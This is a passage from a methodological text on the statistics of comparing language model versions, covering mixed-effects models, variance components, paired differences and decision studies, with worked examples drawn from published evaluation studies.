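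Researchers often leave out the interactions with version. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) models 29,140 scores with a fixed effect for each model and random intercepts for participants and questions, but its main equation has no interaction between model and question. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), which studies how models rate repeated statements in a simulated social network, lets the effect of repetition differ by model. Its only random intercepts are for statements and for simulation runs within them, so it has no term for a statement that one model in particular rates unusually high.

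A random intercept for wording lets each wording shift both versions' scores by the same amount, but it assumes that the gap between versions is the same for every wording. If the gap varies, that variation goes into the residual, and every run counts as independent evidence about the average gap. Almost any gap will then look certain with enough runs, even if they cover only four wordings.

Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of models working at a command line, shows how much a comparison can depend on which sources of variation the analysis includes. The models run inside a harness, software that sets the system message, the tools and the steps of the work. The leaderboard's intervals account only for variation between repeat runs of the same 89 tasks, and they separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. When Messing added variation between tasks and an interaction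 between model and harness with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

Some papers write the version-by-wording interaction as a random slope, `(1 + version | wording)`, which gives each wording its own version gap. This form also allows one version to be more sensitive to wording than the other. With two equally sensitive versions, the slope variance is twice the interaction component, because each gap contains two interaction effects, one from each version. Readers therefore have to halve a slope variance before comparing it with an interaction component from another paper.

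*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* gives sample code with only random intercepts, but advises adding random slopes when the condition varies within items, unless the model then fails to converge. Failing to converge means that the fitting software cannot find a stable solution. This often happens because there is too little data to estimate the slope, so it is poor evidence that the slope is zero. A tester who drops the slope should therefore limit the claim to the wordings tested.

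### Estimating the components

The mean squares in the invented example relied on a complete grid. Likelihood methods also work when some scores are missing, for example because a request timed out or a judge returned no number. They find the variance components that make the observed scores most probable.

Ordinary maximum likelihood underestimates the variances. For the warmth scores 6, 7, 5, 7 and 5, the squared distances from the mean add up to 4, which maximum likelihood divides by the five scores to get 0.8. But the mean was calculated from those same scores, so it is probably closer to them than the true average is. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) corrects for this by removing the fixed effects first and fitting the variances only to what remains. In this example, it divides by 4 instead of 5, which gives 1. Messing, Singh and colleagues, and *Response drift across frontier large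 language models* all use REML. But the REML likelihood depends on which fixed effects the model contains, so a likelihood test of whether to add one, such as a fixed version-by-system-message interaction, requires refitting the models with and without it by ordinary maximum likelihood.

A mixed-effects model also estimates the effect of each individual wording or combination, and it shrinks these estimates toward zero. For a version-by-wording effect, the multiplier is roughly

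σ²(vp) / (σ²(vp) + σ²(e)/n)

where n is the number of runs per cell. With the components of the invented example it is 0.25 for two runs and 0.77 for 20, so an apparent deviation of half a point becomes about 0.1 or 0.4. The shrinkage is sensible because the most extreme of many small averages usually owe a lot to luck. It would be awkward for the versions themselves. If the tester made them random, the model would pull their averages together too, and in a complete grid the multiplier would be the generalizability coefficient. At a coefficient of 0.67, a gap of one point would shrink to 0.67. Fixed versions keep the gap as observed.

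The standard lme4 output gives no interval for a variance component, so the tester has to request one. The estimate plus or minus two standard errors is a poor choice, because a variance cannot fall below zero but may be far larger than the estimate. A profile interval contains every value that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. A bootstrap repeats the analysis on many resampled or simulated datasets. The tester should choose what to resample based on the claim, so generalizing to new wordings requires resampling whole wordings, with both versions' scores attached. *The Dice Roll Method* resamples cells 2,000 times, where each cell is one AI model with one prompt. Its fitted model has the cell as the only random effect, so it cannot separate prompt differences from AI model differences, although the protocol's formula has terms for both.

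A wide interval around a variance estimate can also result from testing only a few prompts. Hardy and Kim estimate 2% for the prompt, with a 95% interval from 0 to 58%, and conclude that prompts can occasionally do great damage without bringing reliable gains. But the interval describes uncertainty about the variance. A few harmless prompting strategies could produce the same long upper tail, because such a small sample gives little information about other strategies.

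### A small share that failed a test of negligibility

In Singh and colleagues' test of emotional attachment, one language model played a user and the model under test replied, for up to 12 turns. The four users were a computer-science student, an office manager who writes fiction, a lawyer and a retired widower. Each followed five patterns, four in which the user grew more attached to the chatbot and a control in which they didn't. The test covered eight models, with five conversations for each combination of model, user and pattern, which gave 800 conversations and 7,516 replies. A judge model rated every reply from 0, for keeping a boundary, to 3, for actively encouraging the attachment.

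The mixed-effects model was

```
score ~ trajectory * target + (1 | character) + (1 | run_id)
```

where `trajectory` is the pattern, `target` the model under test, `character` the user and `run_id` the conversation. Singh and colleagues had predicted that the user would hardly matter. They had also registered a rule in advance, under which they would call the user's effect negligible only if its standard deviation was less than 15% of the residual standard deviation.

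The user accounted for 3.1% of the random variance in the overall score, the conversation for 17.9% and the residual for 78.9%. The user's share failed the rule, although most readers would call it negligible. The ratio of the user standard deviation to the residual standard deviation was √(3.08/78.94), or 0.198, and the user's share would have had to be below about 1.8% to pass. On the three narrower scores for particular kinds of attachment, the ratios were between 0.24 and 0.26. Singh and colleagues followed their rule and reported a minor effect instead of none.

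The residual in that ratio is variation between replies within a conversation. They fitted the model to single replies because, with only one average score per conversation, `run_id` could not be separated from the residual. But their main results compare those averages, and averaging over about nine replies removes much of that variation. The user's standard deviation is about a third of what would remain, more than twice the limit.

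We can't conclude that the user clearly matters, either. Four users give only three degrees of freedom, so even if the model estimated everything else perfectly, a 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 0.11 to 0.74, which includes values on both sides of 0.15. The users also aren't a random sample, because their designers chose them to span age, sex and social situation.

A more serious gap for anyone comparing models is that the formula has no term for differences in how each model responds to each user. The `character` term shifts all eight models equally. If the widower drew more affection from one model and the student from another, that difference would end up mostly in the conversation component. The 3.1% therefore doesn't show that a comparison between two models would hold for another kind of user. Adding `(1 | target:character)` would have tested this, because each model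 was paired with each user 25 times.

### Refusals, ratings and ceilings

A linear model works badly for refusals because each score is 0 or 1 and the model can predict a probability below zero. A logistic model instead models the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability of a refusal. The fixed and random effects add up on that scale, and their sum always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. In lme4, the tester uses the same formula with `glmer` and a binomial family.

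If a new version raises the refusal rate on one request from 30% to 50%, the log-odds of refusal increase by 0.85. The same increase on a request that the old version refuses 2% of the time raises the rate to about 4.5%. A linear model would show a large interaction, since the gap is 20 points on one request and 2.5 on the other, while a logistic model would show none. Both descriptions are correct, so a report that the version gap depends on the wording should name the scale. The 20-point gap is what matters to a user who keeps running into refusals.

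The scale also affects the shares of variance. One way to derive the logistic model is to assume a hidden, continuous tendency to refuse that produces a refusal whenever it crosses a threshold. On that latent scale, the run variance is always π²/3, or 3.29. If wordings have a variance of 1, their latent share is 1/(1 + 3.29), or 23%, whatever the average rate of refusal. On the raw scale of zeros and ones, the same wording effects account for about 17% of the variance when a typical wording draws a refusal half the time, and about 4% when it does so 2% of the time. Two papers could therefore report 23% and 4% for the same behavior. Messing refitted the multiple-choice data with a logistic model and found that test items accounted for 71.4% of the variance, compared with 72.2% in the linear model, and prompts for 6.1%, compared with 2.7%. Items matter most on either scale, but the larger share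 for prompts doesn't mean they matter twice as much as the linear model suggested.

NIST AI 800-3 applies logistic-type mixed models to right-or-wrong answers. In its comparison on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, the mixed models give estimates of generalized accuracy close to those from simple averages, with narrower intervals. However, they require more assumptions, and the narrower intervals are trustworthy only if the mixed model describes the data well. Keller and colleagues also use mixed models to separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. On two reasoning tasks, the AI models averaged roughly 83% correct. They answered each question about tables more consistently than each question about logical fallacies, but their accuracy varied more from one table question to another. Leaving aside differences between AI models, this trade-off follows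 from scoring each answer as zero or one. The total variance then depends only on the average, here 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.14, so if two tasks have the same average, the one with more variation between questions must have less within them.

Warmth scores from 1 to 10 and questionnaire answers from 1 to 5 are ordered, but the steps between them may be unequal. An ordinal logistic model keeps the hidden scale and places a threshold between each pair of neighboring categories. A warmer version shifts responses up that scale, and the thresholds convert each position into a score. *Analyzing LLM Evaluations*, a talk on established statistical methods for these data, recommends beta regression for scores with fixed upper and lower limits, and rank-based methods for rankings. If most scores fall in the middle of the range, a linear model will usually lead to the same conclusion about the versions, and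 its coefficient is easy to interpret because it is in score points.

No statistical model can recover differences that the scale did not record. If the old version gets a 10 for most replies, the new one cannot score higher on those, however warm it is. The run variance also shrinks because nearly every reply gets the same score, so the version may look steadier than it is. The tester needs harder messages or a finer scale. Singh and colleagues had this problem at the bottom of their scale, where the main judge gave 52.4% of replies a zero. They replaced their planned model-based comparisons with Mann-Whitney tests, which use only the ranks of the scores, and recorded the change. These tests handle the many zeros better, but they have no random effect for the user or the conversation.

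A logistic model can also predict the version from the scores. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to six open base models and their instruction-trained versions. Each model answered each item 27 times, with three runs for every combination of three system prompts and three temperatures. The researchers' logistic model predicted whether a set of trait scores came from an instruction-trained model, with random intercepts for model, temperature and prompt. With the other traits held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in openness multiplied the odds by 4.4. Higher neuroticism lowered the odds, and higher agreeableness raised them slightly, though the interval for agreeableness barely excluded no effect.

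This shows that the questionnaire scores can be used to tell the two groups apart, but not how far training moved each trait. Han and colleagues describe the trained models as about 1.5 standard deviations more open, but the coefficient of 1.48 is in log-odds and measures how well openness predicts training, so it does not by itself support that figure. The random intercepts allow a prompt to shift both groups' scores together, but not to change the difference between them, and three prompts or temperatures are very few for estimating a variance. A simpler way to estimate the change in openness would be to make openness the outcome and treat training and temperature as fixed effects. A random slope for training across the six pairs of models would then show whether training had the same effect on each pair.

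### Versions with unequal run variance

lme4 assumes the same run variance for every version, and real models can differ a lot. In Singh and colleagues' data, conversation averages had a standard deviation of 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.43 for Gemini 3 Flash. (Haiku's mean was also 0.14, close to the bottom of the scale, so the floor probably explains part of the difference.)

When two versions have equal numbers of runs, pooling their run variances gives about the right standard error for the gap between them, because the standard error depends on the average of the two variances. When the numbers are unequal, pooling can give the wrong standard error. For example, if one version has a run variance of 0.2 and 30 runs, and the other has a variance of 1.8 and 10 runs, the correct standard error is 0.43, but pooling gives 0.28. The tester can avoid this by making equal numbers of runs or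 by using software that estimates a separate run variance for each version, such as the R packages nlme and brms.

A change in spread may itself be a finding. A version that comforts one bereaved user and lectures the next can have the same average warmth as a version that is moderately warm to both. Han and colleagues tested for a change in spread with Levene's test, which compares groups by how far their scores lie from the middle of the group. After instruction training, scores varied significantly less on all of the six traits except agreeableness. The test assumes that scores are independent, but these came repeatedly from the same few models, so its p-values are probably too small. A mixed-effects model with a separate run variance for each group and random effects for the language models would make the same comparison without that assumption.

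### Bayesian models and small samples

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, recommends Bayesian versions of these models. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which values of an unknown are plausible before the data arrive, and uses the data to update it to a posterior distribution. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) argues that this suits expensive tests with fewer than 20 results per condition, where the approximations behind ordinary standard errors are weakest. It also helps when an interaction is estimated as zero, which often happens in small designs, because the posterior still shows how large the interaction might be.

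In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. A plain average over all questions would be about 78%, because most of them test reasoning, while the Bayesian model estimates overall performance as midway between the two domains. The plain average describes performance on a typical question in this collection, and the Bayesian estimate describes performance in a typical domain. Similarly, if one question in a character test has 40 paraphrases and the others have four, the analyst must choose whether to weight paraphrases or questions equally.

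Priors need closer checking when there are few levels. Luettgau and colleagues describe theirs as mildly informative, but the prior for the spread between domains puts 95% of its weight on standard deviations below 0.2 in log-odds, which is about five percentage points near the middle of the scale. Coding and reasoning turned out to differ by 1.8 log-odds. Thousands of answers easily outweighed the prior in that case, but ten replies per wording might not, and the same prior on a version-by-wording interaction could shrink a real interaction almost to zero. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the prior to see whether they look plausible. Repeating the analysis with a wider prior is just as easy and shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice of prior.

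Their rule for comparing two models is harder to defend. They call the models different if the 95% intervals for their averages do not overlap, and equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. A version with only five runs could have an interval from 10% to 90%, and would then count as equivalent to almost any other model. The posterior distribution of the gap between the two averages is a better basis for comparison. The tester can choose in advance the smallest gap that would matter, say half a point of warmth, and report the probability that the true gap is smaller.

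## When variation within versions hides the difference between them

A mixed-effects model gives the average gap between two versions and its standard error. The standard error depends on the same variance components as the generalizability coefficient. A tester with estimates of those components can therefore calculate the standard error for any design, even before running it.

### The error in a version difference

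Suppose versions A and C both answer nₚ wordings under nₛ system messages, with nᵣ runs in each cell. Each version's average contains the grand mean, the version's own effect and the averages of all the other terms in the score equation. Both versions were tested under the same conditions, so the wording effects, the system-message effects and their interaction are identical in both averages. Subtracting A's average from C's removes them, along with the grand mean.

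The true gap between the versions remains, together with the interactions that involve the version and the run error. Each version has its own interaction effects and its own run errors. The variance of a difference between two independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so every remaining component counts twice:

error variance of the difference = 2 × [σ²(vp)/nₚ + σ²(vs)/nₛ + σ²(vps)/(nₚnₛ) + σ²(e)/(nₚnₛnᵣ)]

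The standard error is the square root of this variance. The term in brackets is the relative error variance from the generalizability coefficient. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, uses the same formula to compare AI systems judged by language models, with test items and judges as the facets.

In the invented example, A averages 3.5 for warmth and C averages 4.5, a gap of 1.0. Each version was tested with four wordings, two runs of each wording, and one system message. The estimated variance was 0.083 for the version-by-wording interaction and 0.5 for runs. The error variance of the gap is therefore 2 × (0.083/4 + 0.5/8) = 0.167, and its standard error is 0.41. This calculation does not include the wording component, which is the largest in the example.

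If the two versions had answered different wordings, the error variance would be 2 × (0.083/4 + 0.556/4 + 0.5/8) = 0.444, and the standard error would rise to 0.67 with the same number of replies.

A tester can also get a standard error that is too small. If the tester ignores the interaction and treats each version's eight replies as independent evidence about the gap, only run error is left, and the standard error is √(2 × 0.5/8), or 0.35. The ordinary formula for two independent samples, applied to all 16 replies, happens to give 0.53, which looks cautious. But this formula includes the wording effects that cancel, and it treats two runs of one wording as if they were two wordings. With 100 runs of each wording it would give about 0.08, although with only four wordings the true standard error cannot fall below 0.20.

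The gap of 1.0 is 2.45 times the correct standard error. In a large sample, a ratio of 1.96 would be enough for significance at the 5% level. Here the standard error comes from the interaction mean square, which has only six degrees of freedom, and its 95% interval runs from 0.26 to 0.90. The t distribution allows for this uncertainty by raising the threshold to 2.45, which puts the result almost exactly at the threshold. The 95% interval for the gap runs from just above 0 to 2.0.

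Three versions also allow three comparisons, and the tester picked the widest gap after seeing the scores. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. The gap would then have to be at least 1.34, so the tester could not claim a difference. A tester who had planned from the start to compare only A and C would not need the correction.

All of this applies to a single system message. If the version-by-system-message component were 0.12, an estimate for system messages in general would have a standard error of 0.64, because that component's contribution shrinks only when results are averaged over several messages.

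### Subtracting question by question

The paired comparison gives a similar result without a variance-component model. The tester subtracts one version's score from the other's on each question and then works only with the differences. The method is much older than language models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended it for comparing them and gave the standard error as

√(variance of the differences / number of questions)

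The variance of the differences equals the sum of the two models' variances minus twice their covariance. The covariance is positive when both models tend to score high on the same questions. In the warmth example, the covariance is the wording component, so pairing removes it. If two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the gap without requiring more calls.

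Applying Miller's formula to A and C gives a larger standard error than the earlier calculation. C leads by 0, 2, 0 and 2 points on the four wordings, an average of 1 point. These differences have a variance of 1.33, so the standard error is √(1.33/4), or 0.58. With three degrees of freedom, the average lead would have to be 1.84 points to reach the 5% level. The earlier calculation, which gave a standard error of 0.41, also used version B, whose four cells showed no interaction, and assumed that all three versions respond equally unevenly to wording. The borderline result for A and C therefore depends partly on a version that is not in the comparison. With so few wordings, the tester should report both standard errors.

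If a test has several questions with several paraphrases each, the paraphrases of one question will probably produce similar gaps. Miller treats each group of related items as a cluster and counts only the clusters as independent. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times as large as the ordinary one. A character test with ten questions and 20 paraphrases of each may have closer to ten independent units than 200.

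Many readers compare versions by checking whether their error bars overlap, which is too strict a test. Stanford AIMS Lab applies the same rule when it describes overlapping 95% intervals between neighboring models as marking the comparisons that a leaderboard cannot support. Two intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the gap between the averages reaches 3.92 standard errors of a single average. A test of the difference between two independent averages needs a gap of only 2.77, because independent errors partly offset each other. Paired data usually need a smaller gap still.

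Miller's fictional models Galleon and Dreadnought score 65.5% and 63.0% on a mathematics test, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. Their separate confidence intervals, 64.1 to 66.9 and 61.6 to 64.4, overlap, but the paired interval for the gap runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points, which excludes zero. Separate intervals cannot reveal this difference because they leave out the covariance between the two models' scores, so developers who want others to compare versions should publish the paired differences or the score on each question.

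The gain from pairing also depends on how much of the remaining error comes from chance in the replies. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise from choosing questions from the noise of sampling different replies to the same question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the tester samples one reply per problem and ignores the pairing. Pairing the problems or averaging over many replies alone reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Doing both helps so much because pairing removes the shared difficulty of the problems, and most of the remaining noise comes from the replies, which averaging reduces.

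Wang also used 500 software tasks to compare two training runs that had started from the same checkpoint. Wang could not distinguish them with an unpaired analysis. In a paired analysis, the gap between them was 1.7 standard errors with one reply per task, and 3.5 when Wang averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints. Successive versions of a product may be similarly closely related, in which case pairing should help more in comparing them than in comparing two unrelated models. However, Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the gain may not be the same when measuring warmth or caution.

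### Three meanings of "swamped"

People who say that noise swamps the difference between two versions may mean that they can't tell from a single reply which version wrote it. In the warmth example, scores for single replies from one version have a variance of 0.556 + 0.083 + 0.5 = 1.14 across wordings and runs, and a standard deviation of 1.07. If the scores are roughly normal and C really is one point warmer than A, a reply from C will outscore a reply from A about 75% of the time when the wordings differ and about 82% of the time when they are the same. These figures matter to a user who has one conversation with each version. Further testing makes the figures more precise but does not reduce the overlap between the two versions' scores.

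The statement may instead mean that the average gap is small compared with its standard error. This is a limitation of the test, and more data can fix it. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at software tasks from three models. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run they used, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. They warn that reported improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the gap between two single runs has a standard error of 2.1 points, so a gain of 2 points is unconvincing. Averaging ten runs of each system would cut the standard error to 0.7 points, and the same gain would then be distinguishable from noise, at least on those tasks.

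In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on small mathematics tests and found that the random seed alone moved scores by 5 to 15 points. They call these figures standard deviations, but the average of 30 independent right-or-wrong answers cannot have a standard deviation above about 9 points, so the larger figures are probably ranges. They also found that the gains reported for several new training methods fall within the original model's chance variation, and took this as a sign that the methods do not significantly outperform that model.

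That comparison is fair for a gain measured in one run but too strict for an average, and several of the original papers had averaged 16 to 64 runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of 8 points, an average of 64 has a standard error of 1 point, so a gain of 5 points can be well established even though it is smaller than the standard deviation of single runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues make a stronger argument with their repeated tests under standard conditions, in which many of the gains shrank or disappeared. Even those averages don't show how the models would do on another 30 questions.

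A difference can also be hidden because its size or direction changes with the wording. The true gap varies across wordings with a standard deviation of √(2σ²(vp)), where σ²(vp) is the interaction component. In the example, this component is estimated at 0.083, which gives a standard deviation of 0.41. If B were warmer by one point on average, it would then be warmer for more than 99% of wordings. If the component were 0.5, the standard deviation would be 1.0, and A would be warmer for about one wording in six. More runs of one of those wordings would only make the tester more certain that the order reverses for that wording.

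Testing more wordings would still give a more precise estimate of the average gap, and someone choosing a version for millions of varied users might need only that. For a company whose users mostly write in one style, the average could favor the wrong version. When the gap reverses under some wordings, the tester should report how it varies and look for what those wordings have in common. A finding that C is warmer toward formal messages and cooler toward slang would probably be more useful than the average.

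### Small shares and undetected differences

The version's share of the variance does not show how well a test has established a gap between versions, because the share describes a single score, while the standard error of the gap also depends on the number of scores. Suppose two versions differ by 0.3 points of warmth and the other variance components are the same as in the example. The version then accounts for about 4% of the variance of a single score. With 100 wordings and two runs of each, the standard error of the gap is 0.08, so the gap is almost four times its standard error. In the original example, the version's share was 13%, but the widest gap among the three versions was only borderline.

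In Anand's data, differences between the AI systems made up only 4.1% to 4.5% of the variance in judged scores on two sets of open-ended prompts, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, so one can tell little from a single score about which system received it. But much of the rest may come from prompts on which every system scores high or every system scores low, and that part cancels when two systems are compared on the same prompts. Finding out whether they differ therefore requires the gap between their average scores and the standard error of that gap.

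A nonsignificant difference doesn't show that the versions are the same. In the warmth example, B scores 0.5 higher than A, with a standard error of 0.41. The 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 1.5, so B could be slightly cooler than A or much warmer. Reporting "no change in warmth" would hide how insensitive the test was.

*terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, a forum post that reanalyzes a public leaderboard, makes this mistake in its wording. It compares all 325 pairs of 26 agents and calls 23% of the pairs "statistically equivalent". The analysis is careful, since it resamples whole tasks and corrects for the number of comparisons. But it tests for differences, and a pair with no significant difference may be equivalent or may differ by too little to detect with 89 tasks.

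To show equivalence, a tester has to choose in advance the smallest gap that would matter, then check that the confidence interval for the gap lies within that margin. Testers usually use the 90% interval, which corresponds to a 5% test against a harmful gap in each direction. Suppose the margin is half a point of warmth and the versions are actually identical. An 80% chance of passing then requires a standard error of about 0.17. With the example's variance components, that takes 23 wordings, each run twice on each version.

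The phrase "minimum detectable difference" can also mislead, because authors calculate it in two ways. Anand multiplies the standard error by 1.96. A true difference of that size would reach significance in only about half of tests, since the observed gap is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. Miller multiplies by 2.8, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of the resulting size. A tester who plans with the smaller figure will miss many of the differences the test was meant to find.

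Anand compared the smaller figure with published claims. With 30 prompts, one judge and one run, the floor on MT-Bench was 0.63 points on a 0-to-5 scale. All 17 improvements that Anand recovered from papers using MT-Bench were below this floor, with a median of 0.17. This is good evidence that such a test could not have confirmed a typical paper's claim, though Anand's floor comes from a different scoring rubric and a judge panel that included a deliberately weak model. The 17 methods may still have brought improvements.

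### Planning a test with a decision study

The formula also works for designs that nobody has run, so a tester can use it to choose a design that fits a budget. Generalizability theorists call this a decision study. Suppose the tester can make 16 calls to each version under one system message, with the variance components from the warmth example.

| Wordings | Runs of each | Standard error of the gap |
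|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.27 |

Run error is the same in every row because the number of replies does not change, while interaction error falls with each added wording. If the number of calls is the only limit, spreading them over new wordings is therefore never worse than repeating old ones, and it is better whenever the versions respond differently to wording.

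With four wordings, no number of repeated runs can bring the standard error below √(2 × 0.083/4), or 0.20. A tester can reach the same precision with 28 calls per version by running 28 wordings once each. The number of system messages also limits precision. If the version-by-system-message component is 0.12, the standard error stays above 0.49 with one system message and above 0.28 with three, even with unlimited wordings.

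Miller calculates the same kind of limit for tests scored right or wrong. In an illustrative case, the test has 198 questions and the true gap between the models has a variance of 1/9 across questions. With one reply per question, the smallest difference the test has an 80% chance of detecting is 13.2 percentage points. Ten replies per question reduce this to 7.5 points, and unlimited replies would reduce it only to about 6.6. With the same variance, Miller calculates that a test needs about 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points, even if the replies add no noise.

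Wang puts more emphasis on repeating replies. Across many tests, Wang found that reply noise in a paired comparison usually exceeds question noise, so averaging over several replies makes a test much more sensitive. This is consistent with the table, because a benchmark such as HumanEval has a fixed set of problems, and once testers have used them all, they can only add more replies. People who test for character can usually write another paraphrase instead.

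Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove run variance, because doing so can increase the variance between questions. Suppose a model's chance of answering yes to a set of yes-or-no questions is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At the ordinary temperature, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the run variance is 1/6, which averaging over repeated runs can remove. At temperature zero, the model always answers yes where its chance was above one half and no everywhere else. The run variance disappears, but the variance between questions triples to 1/4, and repeated runs cannot reduce it. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, fit this account. Run variance was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and variance between questions was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. A low temperature also changes the behavior under test, so a company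 whose product runs at a higher temperature would be measuring behavior its users never see.

### Unequal costs and pilot studies

New wordings may cost more than new runs, especially if a person has to check that each paraphrase asks for the same thing. The best number of runs per wording is then

nᵣ = √[(cost of a wording / cost of a run) × σ²(e)/σ²(vp)]

where a run means one reply from each version, including the scoring. Suppose a checked paraphrase costs two dollars and a run costs two cents. The formula gives about 25 runs. For 20 dollars the tester can have eight wordings with 25 runs of each, and the standard error is 0.16. Nine wordings with two runs of each would cost slightly less and give 0.27. If a language model writes the paraphrases for the price of a run and nobody checks them, the best number falls to two or three.

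Testers usually estimate the variance components from a small pilot. Messing recommends varying everything in the pilot that varies in actual use, then spending the main budget on whatever contributes most error. In Messing's simulations, the pilot's estimates identified the most valuable design change every time under the standard assumptions. A pilot also led to the same general advice as a full study eight times its size.

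The warmth example has 24 scores, about the size of a modest pilot, which is too few for an exact projection. If we take the run variance as exactly 0.5, the interaction component could be anything from zero to about 1.4, and the limit for four wordings would then be between zero and 0.83. The scores are some evidence that more wordings would help, but they don't guarantee a standard error of 0.32. A sensible tester would plan for a larger interaction than the estimate and recalculate halfway through, without looking at which version is ahead.

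Planning around the minimum detectable difference does not require the variance between versions, which is the hardest component to estimate from a few versions. In Anand's data, the interval around the minimum detectable difference extended about 7% either side of the estimate, while the interval around the variance between systems was wider than the estimate itself. Anand therefore treats the detectable difference as the main result and the generalizability coefficient as secondary.

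A pilot needs at least two runs per cell to separate the interaction from run error. In the main study, one run of many wordings may be enough, because the standard error of the gap depends only on the sum of their variances. The tester should also keep the score of every reply, so that run noise can be estimated from the variation within each question. When Wang simulated a test with 100 questions and five repeats, estimates based on the five overall averages had about 500 times the variance of estimates made this way.

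Repeated calls must also generate new responses. Anand found from the response identifiers that the service carrying the requests had stored earlier responses and returned them again. As a result, 99.8% of the repeated judgments were initially identical to the last character, and the measured run variance was zero. Without the identifiers, the judges would have looked perfectly consistent.

Anand also included pairs of reply sets drawn from the same system under identical settings, so the true difference within each pair was zero. Testers can do the same by entering the old version twice under different names. If the analysis finds a significant difference between the copies much more than 5% of the time, the tester has underestimated the run error. The check can't show whether the tester has also underestimated the interaction between version and wording, because two copies of the same version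 respond to each wording in the same way on average.

Messing tested a decision study on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions with an answer key against which the estimates can be checked. Messing gave three strategies the same number of calls. One repeated every question three times under a single prompt. Another asked as many questions as possible, once each, under a single prompt. The third began with a pilot of 30 questions and used the estimated variance components to choose what to add next. It added new questions first, since differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, and then new prompt wordings when the remaining 170 questions ran out.

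At every budget, the strategy with three repeats had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the guided strategy. The single-run strategy did about as well as the guided one until it had used all the questions, after which its error stayed constant. The guided strategy continued to improve and ended with about half that error.

These results are for the accuracy of one model at a time. In a comparison of two models, most of the 80% would cancel because both models answer the same questions. The interaction between question and model would remain, at 10.5% of the variance. Adding questions would probably still help most, but its advantage over adding prompts or runs would be smaller. A decision study for a version comparison should therefore use the formula for the difference, or it will put too much effort into sources of variation that don't affect the result.

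### Precise answers about one condition

More data can make a confidence interval worse if the interval leaves out a source of error. Messing demonstrated this with 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models. Three language models judged the matches in place of people, each with five prompt wordings. The target was the average over all 15 combinations of judge and prompt. Messing then simulated a tester who uses one judge and one prompt and calculates an ordinary 95% interval from the spread of the matches.

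Such intervals contained the target about as often as they should with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. The extra matches narrowed each interval around the average for its own judge and prompt rather than the average over all judges and prompts. Intervals that included the missing sources of variance contained the target at least 95% of the time, but they were wider than necessary for a fixed panel because they also allowed for new judges and prompts.

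A version comparison that uses a single wording has a milder form of the same defect, because only the interaction can shift the interval away from its target. Coverage should therefore fall more slowly, but it will still fall with enough runs.

In Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the harness is a source of variance, as prompt wording is elsewhere. The leaderboard's own intervals ignore variance from the choice of tasks, which Wang calls incorrect. Messing's wider intervals overlap for all 16 neighboring pairs of models. Overlap is not a formal test, but the size of the interaction between model and harness also suggests that neighboring models are hard to separate. Messing estimated the standard deviation of this interaction at 3.5 percentage points, using 22,198 attempts by 17 models under six harnesses. If two models are compared under one harness, the interaction alone gives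 their difference a margin of error of about 9.7 points either way, even with unlimited tasks. Averaging over all six harnesses would reduce the margin to about 4 points.

The gaps near the top of the leaderboard are smaller than that. In the forum post's version of the data, the agents ranked 5th to 13th all score between 62% and 67%. The post tests the differences and finds that 24 of the 25 neighboring pairs are too close to separate, even before allowing for new harnesses. Variation between tasks is therefore enough to make the ranking uncertain, and variation between harnesses adds to the uncertainty.

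A company that will use only one harness can treat it as fixed and leave it out of the error. The harness effect may also have a cause that the tester can remove. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of the same test, found that switching an OpenAI model from one harness to another lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 points, and that giving each task more resources closed the gap. The slower harness had apparently run out of time. Before counting an interaction between harness and version as error, the tester should check whether one version was cut off more often than the other.

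## The judge as a source of variance

The warmth scores in the invented example came from a single judge, so they reflect that judge's habits as well as the versions' behavior. Another judge might score every reply lower, or agree about most replies but rate version C's condolences lower. To measure such differences, a tester has several judges rate the same replies and adds the judge to the score equation.

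### Which judge effects cancel

Suppose every judge rates every reply at least once, under one system message. When judge j rates the reply from version v to wording p in run r for the kth time, the score is

Xᵥₚᵣⱼₖ = μ + Vᵥ + Pₚ + (VP)ᵥₚ + Rᵥₚᵣ + Jⱼ + (VJ)ᵥⱼ + (PJ)ₚⱼ + (RJ)ᵥₚᵣⱼ + Eᵥₚᵣⱼₖ

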